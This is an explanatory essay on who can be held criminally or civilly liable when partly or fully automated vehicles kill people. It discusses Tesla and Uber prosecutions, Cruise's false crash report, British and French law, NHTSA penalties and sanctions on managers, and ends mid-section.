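On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when it left a freeway near Los Angeles at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic. The crash killed Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Fortune (2022) described the charges against Riad as the first to involve a widely used driving technology.

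Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, which let him accept conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. The judge instead gave him two years of probation, 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and a "hospital and morgue program", according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*.

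A later hearing set the restitution the driver owed at just over $23,000. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reported that, on the same day, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system meant to make drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family said the crash would probably not have happened if Autopilot had worked only on controlled-access highways. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* said Tesla should have built in the same limit.

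Alcazar Lopez's estranged wife, Lorena Ochoa, thought probation was too lenient and wanted harsher consequences for both Riad and Tesla. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), thought it valid to argue both that people should answer for failing to control a two-ton vehicle and that nothing suggested Riad had meant to kill anyone. The second argument bears more on the sentence than on guilt, because manslaughter by gross negligence does not require intent. Smith also said Tesla's engineers could be expected to know that people would come to trust such systems too much.

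The most recent of the three cases is still open. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Marta Avila, 76, who was inside. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), not Autopilot as early reports said, though both are level 2 driver assistance. The NTSB's preliminary *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

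The driver, Michael Butler, was making deliveries for DoorDash. He told investigators that the car had been driving itself and that he had passed out. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. Investigators say he never touched the brake and had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Police arrested him for manslaughter on 1 July. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reported that he had not entered a plea by mid-July.

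In Texas, manslaughter means causing a death recklessly, so prosecutors will have to prove that Butler consciously disregarded a serious risk, which he could not have done if he was unconscious when he pressed the accelerator. The searches might be evidence that he sped up on purpose because the car was too cautious for him, but many drivers must have had the same complaint and not floored the accelerator on a residential street. Since the data suggest that Butler, rather than the software, made the car speed up, the case is closer to an ordinary speeding death than Riad's was. Avila's family has sued both Butler and Tesla.

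These prosecutions cover a small part of the problem. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that federal regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which they suspected that driver assistance was in use, and that about two dozen people died in those crashes. In some of them, the person killed was the driver. Because Vasquez and Riad both took plea deals, no jury had to decide how much a badly designed system reduces the guilt of the person who relied on it.

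### Why companies are hard to convict of homicide

An inattentive driver is fairly easy to prosecute. Everyone knows that drivers must watch the road, and a camera may have recorded where the driver was looking. To convict the company, prosecutors must first establish what somebody there knew. At Uber, an engineer might have known that the software lost track of people whenever their classification changed, and a supervisor might have known that test drivers looked at their phones, without either knowing enough to be reckless. American courts have not settled whether prosecutors may combine what different employees knew, so this might not be enough to convict the company.

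Many laws also require someone senior to be at fault. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of a crime such as manslaughter only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the conduct. Arizona has a similar rule for most felonies. The federal rule is broader, and almost any employee's crime can count as the company's, but it rarely applies to road deaths because states normally prosecute homicide. In the invented taxi crash, a prosecutor might also be able to use the engineer's written warning to convict the company, if the manager who ignored it was senior enough.

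English law used to make it even harder to convict a company. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. A public inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But the manslaughter case against the owner, P&O European Ferries, collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not show, as the law then required, that one person senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty. Parliament changed the test for companies in 2007, but prosecutors must still show that the way senior managers ran the company's activities was a substantial part of the failure.

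Causation is also harder to prove against a company. Uber could have pointed to Vasquez's phone use, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's light oversight of testing, all of which the NTSB listed as causes or contributing factors. These would not necessarily have been a defence, because a death can have several legal causes, and a company that puts one person in a car to watch it for hours can foresee that she will stop watching. But a jury would have had to be sure of each link in the chain of causation beyond reasonable doubt.

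Prosecutors would also have needed a standard to judge Uber against, and in 2018 there was little agreement on what reasonable care in testing a self-driving car required. The NTSB noted that federal guidance gave no means of evaluating a driving system. Uber also had reasons for some of its choices, since a test car that brakes hard for every false alarm is dangerous to the traffic behind it. Fortune reported that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, kept two people in each test car. That would have been useful evidence against Uber, but one competitor's more careful practice does not prove a crime.

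Polk may still have been wrong, despite these obstacles. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A prosecutor could have asked why nobody had made the change earlier, although fixing software after a crash is weak evidence that it was criminal not to fix it before.

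### Does the driver take the blame for the system?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the human closest to it tends to take the blame, even if that person had limited control over it. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside, because blaming the person protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, attention focused heavily on the operators or pilots and less on the design of their controls.

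Vasquez fits this description in part. Uber gave her a monotonous task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and switched off a backup brake. She received a new criminal conviction, and prosecutors never charged the company. But she had more control than the metaphor implies. She could have put the phone away, and the NTSB thought that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Convicting a driver also does not by itself excuse anyone else. Elish's argument works best as a criticism of where investigations stop, and it does not show that Vasquez should have gone free. It fits the Katy case badly if, as investigators allege, the driver overrode the system himself.

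Experiments give some support to the idea that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame in imaginary cases where a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only the human or only the machine had erred, participants put more blame on the one that had erred. When both had, they blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore underreact to faulty software, and suggested setting safety standards through national laws instead of verdicts.

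Beckers, Siebert and colleagues found that participants put most of the blame for a crash on the driver, even though they accepted that automation had made the driver less able to prevent it (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, 2022).

In a third set of experiments, by contrast, people blamed the machine more. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Peng Liu and Yong Du, 2022) reports that 1,045 participants, given descriptions of equivalent crashes caused either by the human or by the automation, judged the automation's crashes more harshly. They also assigned more blame to the automation and its makers than to a human who caused the same harm. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if people judge a machine harshly when it alone fails but mainly blame the human when both fail. Both failed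 in the Tempe and Gardena crashes. In *Benavides*, too, the jury found both the driver and the manufacturer at fault, and assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. However, participants in such studies read short descriptions and do not hear weeks of expert evidence about what a manufacturer knew.

### Laws that protect the user

Some countries have legislated in advance to protect the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for what the car does. In Britain, under Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this person, called the user-in-charge, commits no offence arising from the way an authorised vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is on. The immunity covers causing death by dangerous driving as well as minor offences such as speeding. It extends to the moments after a handover. If the car steers towards a cyclist and returns control half a second before hitting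 her, the user is guilty only if what he did in that half second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The protection covers only how the car is driven, so a user can still be guilty of an offence for being drunk or unlicensed. It normally ends if the car asks the user to take over and he does not do so in the time allowed, although he may keep it if the vehicle then breaches certain safety requirements of its authorisation. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking once the user has walked away. A user also loses it if he deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the system runs where it is not authorised to, or knows that somebody else has done so.

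In a criminal trial, the user has to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time and that the takeover period had not run out. The evidence for both will usually be data from the car, so an innocent user may depend on records that the manufacturer holds.

The same part of the Act creates new offences, some of them with very long maximum sentences.

| Conduct | Maximum prison term | Maximum if someone dies |
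|---|---|---|
| Switching on self-driving when the vehicle is obviously in a dangerous state | 2 years | Life |
| Using a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing it | 2 years | Life |
| Causing danger on the road that makes an automated vehicle commit a traffic infraction and kill or seriously injure someone (not in Scotland) | n/a | 14 years |

A user who sets off with a visibly smashed sensor could therefore face a life sentence even though the car did all the driving. The third offence is aimed at people such as pranksters who interfere with traffic signs.

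None of Part 2 was in force when the Act became law in May 2024. Drivers cannot rely on the immunity until the government authorises a vehicle, which it does not expect to do under the full scheme before the second half of 2027. Even then, the user's immunity will not automatically make the manufacturer guilty of causing a death. To hold manufacturers accountable, Britain relies on regulators and on separate offences for companies and their managers.

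Under France's Ordinance 2021-443 of April 2021, a vehicle's manufacturer can be guilty of unintentional homicide or injury if someone dies or is injured while an automated driving system is in control and the driver is using it within its permitted conditions. The driver is not criminally responsible for offences that result from the car's manoeuvres during that time, but becomes responsible again after taking over or failing to take over in the time allowed after a request. The driver must also respond to police instructions and make way for emergency vehicles. These rules have applied since September 2022.

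Under the French rule, a prosecutor still has to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, for example by carelessness or by breaking a safety rule. French law also holds a company criminally responsible only for offences committed on its behalf by its governing bodies or representatives, so the prosecutor must still find fault high enough in the company. This is somewhat easier than in Arizona, because French courts can convict a company for ordinary negligence even if it contributed to the death only indirectly, while an individual in the same position must have committed a more serious fault. No conviction of a manufacturer under the ordinance is publicly known.

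Neither law would have helped the three American drivers. Riad and Butler were using driver assistance, and in both Britain and France a person using driver assistance is still the driver. Vasquez was supervising a prototype that nobody had approved to drive without supervision. The British and French rules protect people who are legally allowed to stop watching the road, which almost nobody using automation in a private car today is allowed to do.

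### When there is nobody to punish

Removing the driver from the list of defendants may leave nobody who deserves punishment. In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that when something causes serious harm, people want to find a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and its manufacturers and programmers will often have done nothing bad enough to deserve it either. People will then want retribution but have no proper target for it, which Danaher called the "retribution gap". He warned that this could lead to scapegoating or weaken public trust in the law.

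Some scholars have considered putting the machine itself on trial. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes three models proposed by the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy. Under the first, the AI is a tool of the person who used it. Under the second, a programmer or user is guilty if the crime was a foreseeable result of what they did. Under the third, a sufficiently autonomous AI is itself guilty. Convicting the AI would do little for a bereaved family, since a driving system has no money or liberty to lose and, as far as anyone knows, would not be distressed by a conviction.

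Danaher's claim about manufacturers is the easiest to dispute, because whether anyone at the company deserves punishment depends on what they knew and did. The manager in the invented taxi crash had a written warning and could have taken a cheap precaution, so there is no gap in his case, though a prosecutor would still have to prove it. There is a gap when a competent company tests carefully and fixes the faults it finds, but its car still kills someone through an error nobody foresaw. Such deaths will make up a larger share of the total if companies get better at safety.

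Another reply is that the law need not satisfy every wish for retribution. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld argued in *Debunking (the) Retribution Gap* (2020) that the urge to punish may be a poor guide to what anyone deserves, especially when its object is a machine. Danaher himself saw that the gap might help opponents of retributive punishment argue for a system built on preventing harm and compensating victims. Families may not be content with that. Ochoa wanted both the driver and the company punished. If a driverless taxi had killed Alcazar Lopez without any negligence by its operator, the state could still have suspended the fleet, but it could not have sentenced anyone.

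## What can regulators do to a firm, short of prison?

Regulators can act against a company without proving a crime. In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and the states decide who may run them on public roads. The federal regulator can require recalls and impose civil penalties, while a state can bar a company's whole fleet from its roads. The robotaxi company Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines and penalties for withholding facts about a 2023 crash, but losing its California permits almost certainly cost it far more.

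### Federal rules

Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a car before it goes on sale, but investigates if the car appears not to meet the standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights, and cover little of how well software drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to cars without pedals. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reported that NHTSA called whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation a separate matter. The taxi in the invented crash could therefore have met every federal standard. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

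Nobody checks the driving in advance, so NHTSA has to learn about problems afterwards. A standing order from 2021 makes companies report certain crashes that involve an automated driving system or level 2 driver assistance. They originally had one day to report a serious crash and now have five. These reports have led to investigations. In May 2026, NHTSA began examining the robotaxi developer Avride after crashes in Texas, using the company's own reports and footage of several incidents. Among other weaknesses, it suspected that Avride's system responded poorly to stationary objects partly blocking a lane, such as roadworks. But the order works only if companies report on time. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) records that the agency opened an audit of Tesla in August 2025 over the timeliness of its reports.

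If a vehicle has a safety defect or fails a standard, the manufacturer must tell owners and fix it for free. Most manufacturers start recalls themselves, sometimes under pressure, but NHTSA can also order a recall. When the fault is in the software, the company may fix it with an over-the-air update. Such updates reach drivers quickly, but they also make recalls cheap, so the threat of a recall does little to deter carelessness.

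Investigations can also take years. In 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility, after crashes including one that killed Johna Story in Arizona. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the agency had moved to the second stage, an engineering analysis, and was asking Tesla for more data. Drivers could keep using the system during the investigation.

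*Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets a maximum civil penalty of $27,874 for each violation. Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, but the total for a related series of violations is capped at $139,356,994, which a company reaches at about 5,000 cars at the maximum fine. Agencies normally raise these amounts every year with inflation. They could not do so for 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price figure that the law requires, according to Stars Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026), an article about another transport agency.

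General Motors had revenue of about $187 billion in 2024, so it took in the amount of the cap in under seven hours. For a fault in 2.6 million vehicles, the number covered by the audit of Tesla's crash reports, the cap comes to $54 a car. A company that saves $100 a car by leaving out a safety feature would still save money after paying the maximum, if it faced no other costs. NHTSA can exceed the cap when it finds several unrelated series of violations. Ford agreed to a $165 million penalty in 2024 over slow recalls and inaccurate information, although it had to pay only $65 million up front.

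Oddly, the maximum fines are lower for knowingly submitting false information than for failing to file a report. A company that fails to file a required report can owe $27,874 a day, up to the main cap. If it knowingly submits false information after certifying it as accurate, the specific penalty is at most $6,823 a day and about $1.4 million in total. NHTSA may be able to avoid this lower cap by treating a misleading report as an incomplete one, and lying to a federal agency can also be a crime.

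Congress has not changed any of this in 2026, but two bills would add new duties. The BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of autonomous trucks and buses to produce a "safety case", a documented argument that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A House committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). It was still not law in mid-November, when the Democrat likely to chair that committee next year said he would not start over (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

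The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, introduced in the House in February, would require a safety case for cars as well. A manufacturer that sold cars without one would face the existing capped penalty. The bill would also stop states from banning the sale of vehicles that have a safety case, and from requiring separate crash reports. Companies would get at least 30 days to report a crash to the federal government, but most would also have to report how many miles their systems drive, which would let NHTSA calculate crash rates. Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told Congress that an earlier draft required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does and let manufacturers hide the details of crashes. His concern about reporting is reasonable, because regulators cannot penalise a company for a problem they don't know about.

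### The Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or conventional mirrors. On 3 September 2026, the company put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after self-certifying that they met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind the certification and the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the car.

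A week later, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it did not answer fully and truthfully (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answer contains no information.

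Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead, as the robotaxi company Zoox did. But an exemption covers only 2,500 vehicles a year, and Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) pointed out. Tesla's likely argument that the rules don't apply has some merit, since a rule about what the driver must be able to see makes little sense for a car that has no driver. However, NHTSA has proposed in 2026 to exempt cars without manual controls from several such rules, which would hardly be necessary if those cars were already exempt. NHTSA insists that the existing standards stay in force until it finishes rewriting them.

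If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab does not comply, a penalty of $27,874 for each of 1,000 cars would come to about $28 million. The federal ban on selling or introducing vehicles that fail a standard is a bigger threat to Tesla, because adding a steering wheel would require changes to the hardware, not just the software. But NHTSA may change the standards before it reaches a conclusion, which would remove most of the problem for cars built afterwards.

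### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA by videoconference but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left it out. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account then or in a second report ten days after the crash. These facts come from *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release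 from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had not shown it the dragging either, which the company disputed at the time.

Four authorities then imposed sanctions on the company.

| Authority | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver |
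| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million civil penalty and at least two years of closer oversight |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

NHTSA's penalty was part of a consent order, a settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's terms. The order also required Cruise to produce a plan for better reporting and meet the agency every quarter, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise told NHTSA that it had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

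There is no public record of charges against any individual. A federal investigator said the agreement "holds Cruise, LLC and its employees accountable", but it punished only the company. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other managers the following month. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California cited the departure of the employees responsible as one reason for settling with the company, but did not explain why it had charged none of them. Since a company's intent normally comes from its employees, Cruise's admission implies that at least one of them meant to influence the investigation. But a law firm hired by Cruise had found no proof that its staff intended to deceive regulators, and an individual facing prison would have fought the case much harder than a company facing a $500,000 fine.

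The three penalties came to $2.1 million, less than a thousandth of the roughly $2.7 billion that Cruise lost in 2023. The company reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million, several times the total of the penalties.

The permit suspension was more costly than the federal penalties and came sooner, 22 days after the crash rather than about a year. The DMV suspended the permits with no end date but still let Cruise test cars with a safety driver, although Fortune (2024) described the suspension as a revocation. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, although no regulator elsewhere had ordered it to. In November, it recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update.

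General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The company cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. It had reason to worry about costs even without the suspension, since Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 with no comparable scandal. The loss of the California permits did not by itself force General Motors out, because Cruise had returned to the roads in Arizona and Texas during 2024 with human drivers at the wheel.

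Still, the suspension shut Cruise out of its most important market and let its rival Waymo expand there unopposed. Cruise also lost its leaders and much of its credibility because of how it handled the crash. The suspension ended the driverless service in San Francisco and probably hastened General Motors' exit from the business, but there is no good way to tell whether the company would have stayed otherwise.

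Cruise's experience suggests that a company whose business depends on a permit has much more to fear from losing it than from the usual fine. A suspension also protects the public immediately, without proof that anyone was at fault. But it hurts passengers and employees who did nothing wrong, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, it may cause more crashes than it prevents. A regulator may also hesitate to suspend a fleet that a city has come to rely on. Regulators cannot use this threat against a manufacturer that sells driver assistance to private motorists, because neither the company nor the motorist needs a special permit for the system.

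### California and Texas

California's April 2026 rules let the state restrict a fleet instead of suspending it. They also introduced notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, which go to the manufacturer. In September 2025, police in San Bruno had stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. A notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can consider it when deciding whether to restrict or suspend a permit. A single illegal turn therefore has almost no consequence for the company, but the DMV could bar its cars from a junction where they had made fifty.

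A robotaxi company in California needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars and to put them into service, and a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Texas requires much less. Until 2026, a company needed no state permit to run driverless vehicles there. A 2025 law now requires authorisation from the Texas DMV for commercial driverless service, and the state began enforcing it on 28 May 2026.

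To get authorisation in Texas, a company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, stop safely if the driving system fails, and comply with federal standards. It must also have insurance and give emergency services a plan for dealing with the vehicles. The department relies mostly on these declarations and does not test how the vehicles drive. It can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the driving system the vehicle's operator under traffic law, so the owner can be ticketed for violations.

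Tesla's declaration to Texas covers federal standards. If NHTSA concludes from its investigation that the Cybercab does not comply with them, the declaration would be wrong, and the state could take the cars off the road without waiting for a recall.

### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle runs with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee it. If either company fails to meet its obligations, the government can use three civil sanctions.

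Under section 34 of the Act, the government can issue a compliance notice, which orders the company to end a breach or prevent another one, for example by keeping its taxis away from roadworks. A redress notice, under section 35, requires the company to make amends to people who suffered from its failure. Section 36 allows a monetary penalty. The government can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and the Act contains separate criminal offences over safety information, some of which can apply to managers.

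The Act leaves the size of the penalties to regulations that are not yet in force. A fixed maximum could be as trivial for a large carmaker as the American cap, while one based on turnover would grow with the company. For example, a maximum of 1% of turnover would be about $1.9 billion for a company the size of General Motors, more than 13 times the American cap.

### Sanctions on managers

All these sanctions apply to the company, so a manager who ignored an engineer's warning might keep his bonus for launching on time. Disqualification, bonus recovery and outside monitoring can affect managers without sending them to prison.

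Disqualification bans a person from running a company. British courts can impose a ban of up to 15 years, for instance after a conviction for a serious offence connected with managing a company. In the United States, courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from leading public companies, but NHTSA cannot ban a car executive over a safety failure. A ban would stop a manager from repeating an unsafe decision at another robotaxi firm. The threat of losing a career is serious for an ambitious 45-year-old, but much less so for someone about to retire. A banned manager could also keep influencing decisions as an adviser, and the authorities might find it hard to show that he was really managing the company.

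Recovering a bonus takes away part of what a manager gained by cutting corners. American stock exchanges make listed companies reclaim executives' incentive pay when corrected accounts show that it was too high, even if the executives were not at fault. No equivalent rule covers unsafe vehicles. In 2023 the Justice Department began a three-year pilot program that reduced a company's criminal fine by the amount the company recovered from employees involved in wrongdoing.

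Withholding a bonus is easier than recovering it, because the manager may have spent the money and employment law may protect it. If the taxi company had held back the manager's launch bonus for three years, it could have cancelled the payment when the crash happened, eight months after the warning. The company would need a contract that allowed this and a board willing to use it, and a board that had pushed for the early launch might be unwilling. Even then, the manager could lose only the bonus, which may be small compared with his salary and shares.

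An outside monitor is an independent expert, usually paid by the company, who checks whether it is carrying out promised reforms and reports to the authorities. NHTSA's 2024 settlement with Ford provided for this kind of independent oversight, whereas Cruise reported to prosecutors on its own progress. A monitor can read internal messages and interview engineers, and might therefore find a buried warning before anyone gets hurt. Managers may also respond to warnings more carefully if they expect someone to read their replies.

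But a monitor usually arrives only after a disaster and leaves after a few years. Monitors can recommend changes but normally cannot order them, and one who knows corporate law may not understand why a driving system loses track of pedestrians. Monitoring also doesn't punish the person who made the original decision. At Cruise, monitoring would have had little time to work, because General Motors gave up on robotaxis less than four weeks after the agreement with prosecutors.

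## Which laws can already send a manager to prison over an unsafe machine?

Several laws allow a court to imprison a manager over an unsafe machine, but those written for vehicles mostly punish hiding a danger from the regulator. Britain has the most detailed set of these laws, with sentences of up to 14 years, but they are not yet in force. In the United States, misleading the vehicle regulator about a deadly defect carries up to 15 years in prison, while knowingly selling the defective car is not in itself a federal crime. The rules are stricter for food, drugs and medical devices, where an executive can be guilty without knowing about the violation.

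### Britain's offences

Before a vehicle can legally drive itself in Britain, the government has to judge whether it is safe, and most of the evidence will come from the manufacturer or operator. Sections 24 to 27 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* make it a crime to falsify or withhold that evidence.

| Offence | Who can commit it | What prosecutors must prove | Defence | Maximum prison term |
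|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving misleading safety information, or failing to give required information (section 24) | The manufacturer or operator | The information was misleading or missing, and relevant to safety | The company took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
| Destroying, altering or suppressing required safety information (section 24) | Anyone | An intention to keep accurate information from the government | None in the section | 5 years |
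| Either of the above, followed by a death or serious injury (section 25) | Anyone guilty of the original offence | The information would have revealed a greater risk of the kind of incident that then happened | The offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk | 14 years |
| Being the nominated individual when the company commits an offence (section 26) | The person the company named | The company's offence and the nomination | The individual took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence | 5 years |
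| Consenting to or conniving in the company's offence (section 27) | A senior manager | The company's offence and the manager's consent or connivance | None in the section | 5 years |

A guilty company pays a fine, and prosecutors do not have to show that it meant to mislead anyone. Information is relevant to safety if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Section 20 creates a separate offence, with a maximum of two years in prison, for companies and named employees who ignore a formal demand for information or give misleading answers.

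Section 15 lets the government require each company to name a "nominated individual" who is responsible for the information it submits, and that person has to agree. If the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated individual commits it too, unless she can prove that she did everything reasonable to prevent it. The company's own defence does not affect her liability, so a jury could acquit the company because its procedures were sound and still convict the individual who failed to follow them.

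The offences come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official advisers on law reform. The Commissions had first proposed prosecuting any director whose neglect led to an offence. The developer Five AI replied that a finance chief would know too little about safety to contribute usefully. Another developer, Wayve, said that some of the industry's most senior people were technical leads who managed nobody. The Commissions then limited liability for carelessness to the person who signs the company's safety case. Other senior managers are guilty only if they knew about the offence or deliberately ignored it.

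The Law Commissions considered making prosecutors prove that the offence was due to the nominated individual's neglect, as British health and safety law does for managers. They decided instead that she should have to prove that she took care, because she knows what checks she made and can record them, while prosecutors would struggle to show what she had failed to do. California's rule is more lenient. Someone at the manufacturer must certify under penalty of perjury that an application to deploy driverless cars is correct, but a false statement is not perjury if the person honestly believes it.

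It is unclear whether nominated individuals and senior managers could face the 14-year maximum, and a court may have to decide. Sections 26 and 27 mention only the offences in sections 20 and 24. But section 25 applies to any person who "has committed an offence" under section 24, and sections 26 and 27 make these individuals guilty of that offence. A summary from the Scottish Law Commission also recommended the higher sentence for senior managers. The government's *Explanatory Notes* to the Act, however, describe the aggravated offence of giving misleading information as one for companies.

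None of these sections was in force in June 2026. They and the rest of the authorisation scheme are not expected before the second half of 2027. The government still has to write much of the detail, and the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) invited evidence on it until March 2026. If the final regulations do not require companies to nominate anyone, section 26 will have no effect.

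The Act's rules on permits for automated passenger services mostly took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. A company could therefore be carrying passengers in Britain before anyone can go to prison under section 24 for misleading the government about its vehicles.

### A near miss goes missing

Suppose the taxi company in the invented crash applies for authorisation in Britain once the Act is in force, and the rules require it to report every near miss in testing. In one test, a car came within a metre of a worker who had stepped out from behind a parked digger. The manager deletes the record of this near miss before the company sends the file to the government.

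If he did it to hide the incident from the government, he is guilty under section 24 whatever his rank, and faces up to five years in prison. If he said he took the entry for a sensor error, the case would depend on whether he really believed that. A message asking a colleague to keep quiet would be strong evidence against him.

The company is guilty too, unless it can prove due diligence, which would be difficult if one manager could edit the file without leaving a trace. The nominated individual signed the file without knowing about the deletion. She would probably have a defence if she had arranged for someone to compare the file with the cars' raw data and the manager had altered that data as well, but probably not if she had signed 900 pages in an afternoon. The chief executive commits no offence if he never heard about the near miss, but if he knew of the deletion and let the file go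 out, he connived in it.

Suppose that one of the taxis kills a man who steps out from behind an excavator. The missing entry would have warned of this kind of incident, so the manager's maximum sentence rises to 14 years. Prosecutors would have to prove that the entry would have made a reasonable person see a greater risk, but not that the government would have kept the taxis off the road if it had known.

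The aggravated offence can apply even if the hidden information does not match the fatal crash exactly. The Scottish Law Commission gave the example of a company that suppresses two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, which showed that its sensors worked badly at night. If the car later hits a tree at night because of the same problem and kills the people inside, the offence should apply, but it should not apply to a crash in daylight. The manager at the taxi company would also have a defence if engineers had fixed the fault before the fatal crash, because his deletion would by then have made little difference to the risk.

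In the original version of the example, the manager hid nothing. He received a written warning, set it aside and launched on schedule. That is not an offence under section 24 unless the company had to tell the government about the problem. The Law Commissions considered a continuing duty to report new safety information, but thought it would be too hard to say when a suspicion became knowledge that a company must disclose. They expected the regulator to question the company regularly instead, for example about whether it knew of any other safety concerns. Whether this manager committed a crime could therefore depend on whether the regulator asked during the eight months between the warning and the crash.

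### Misleading the American regulator

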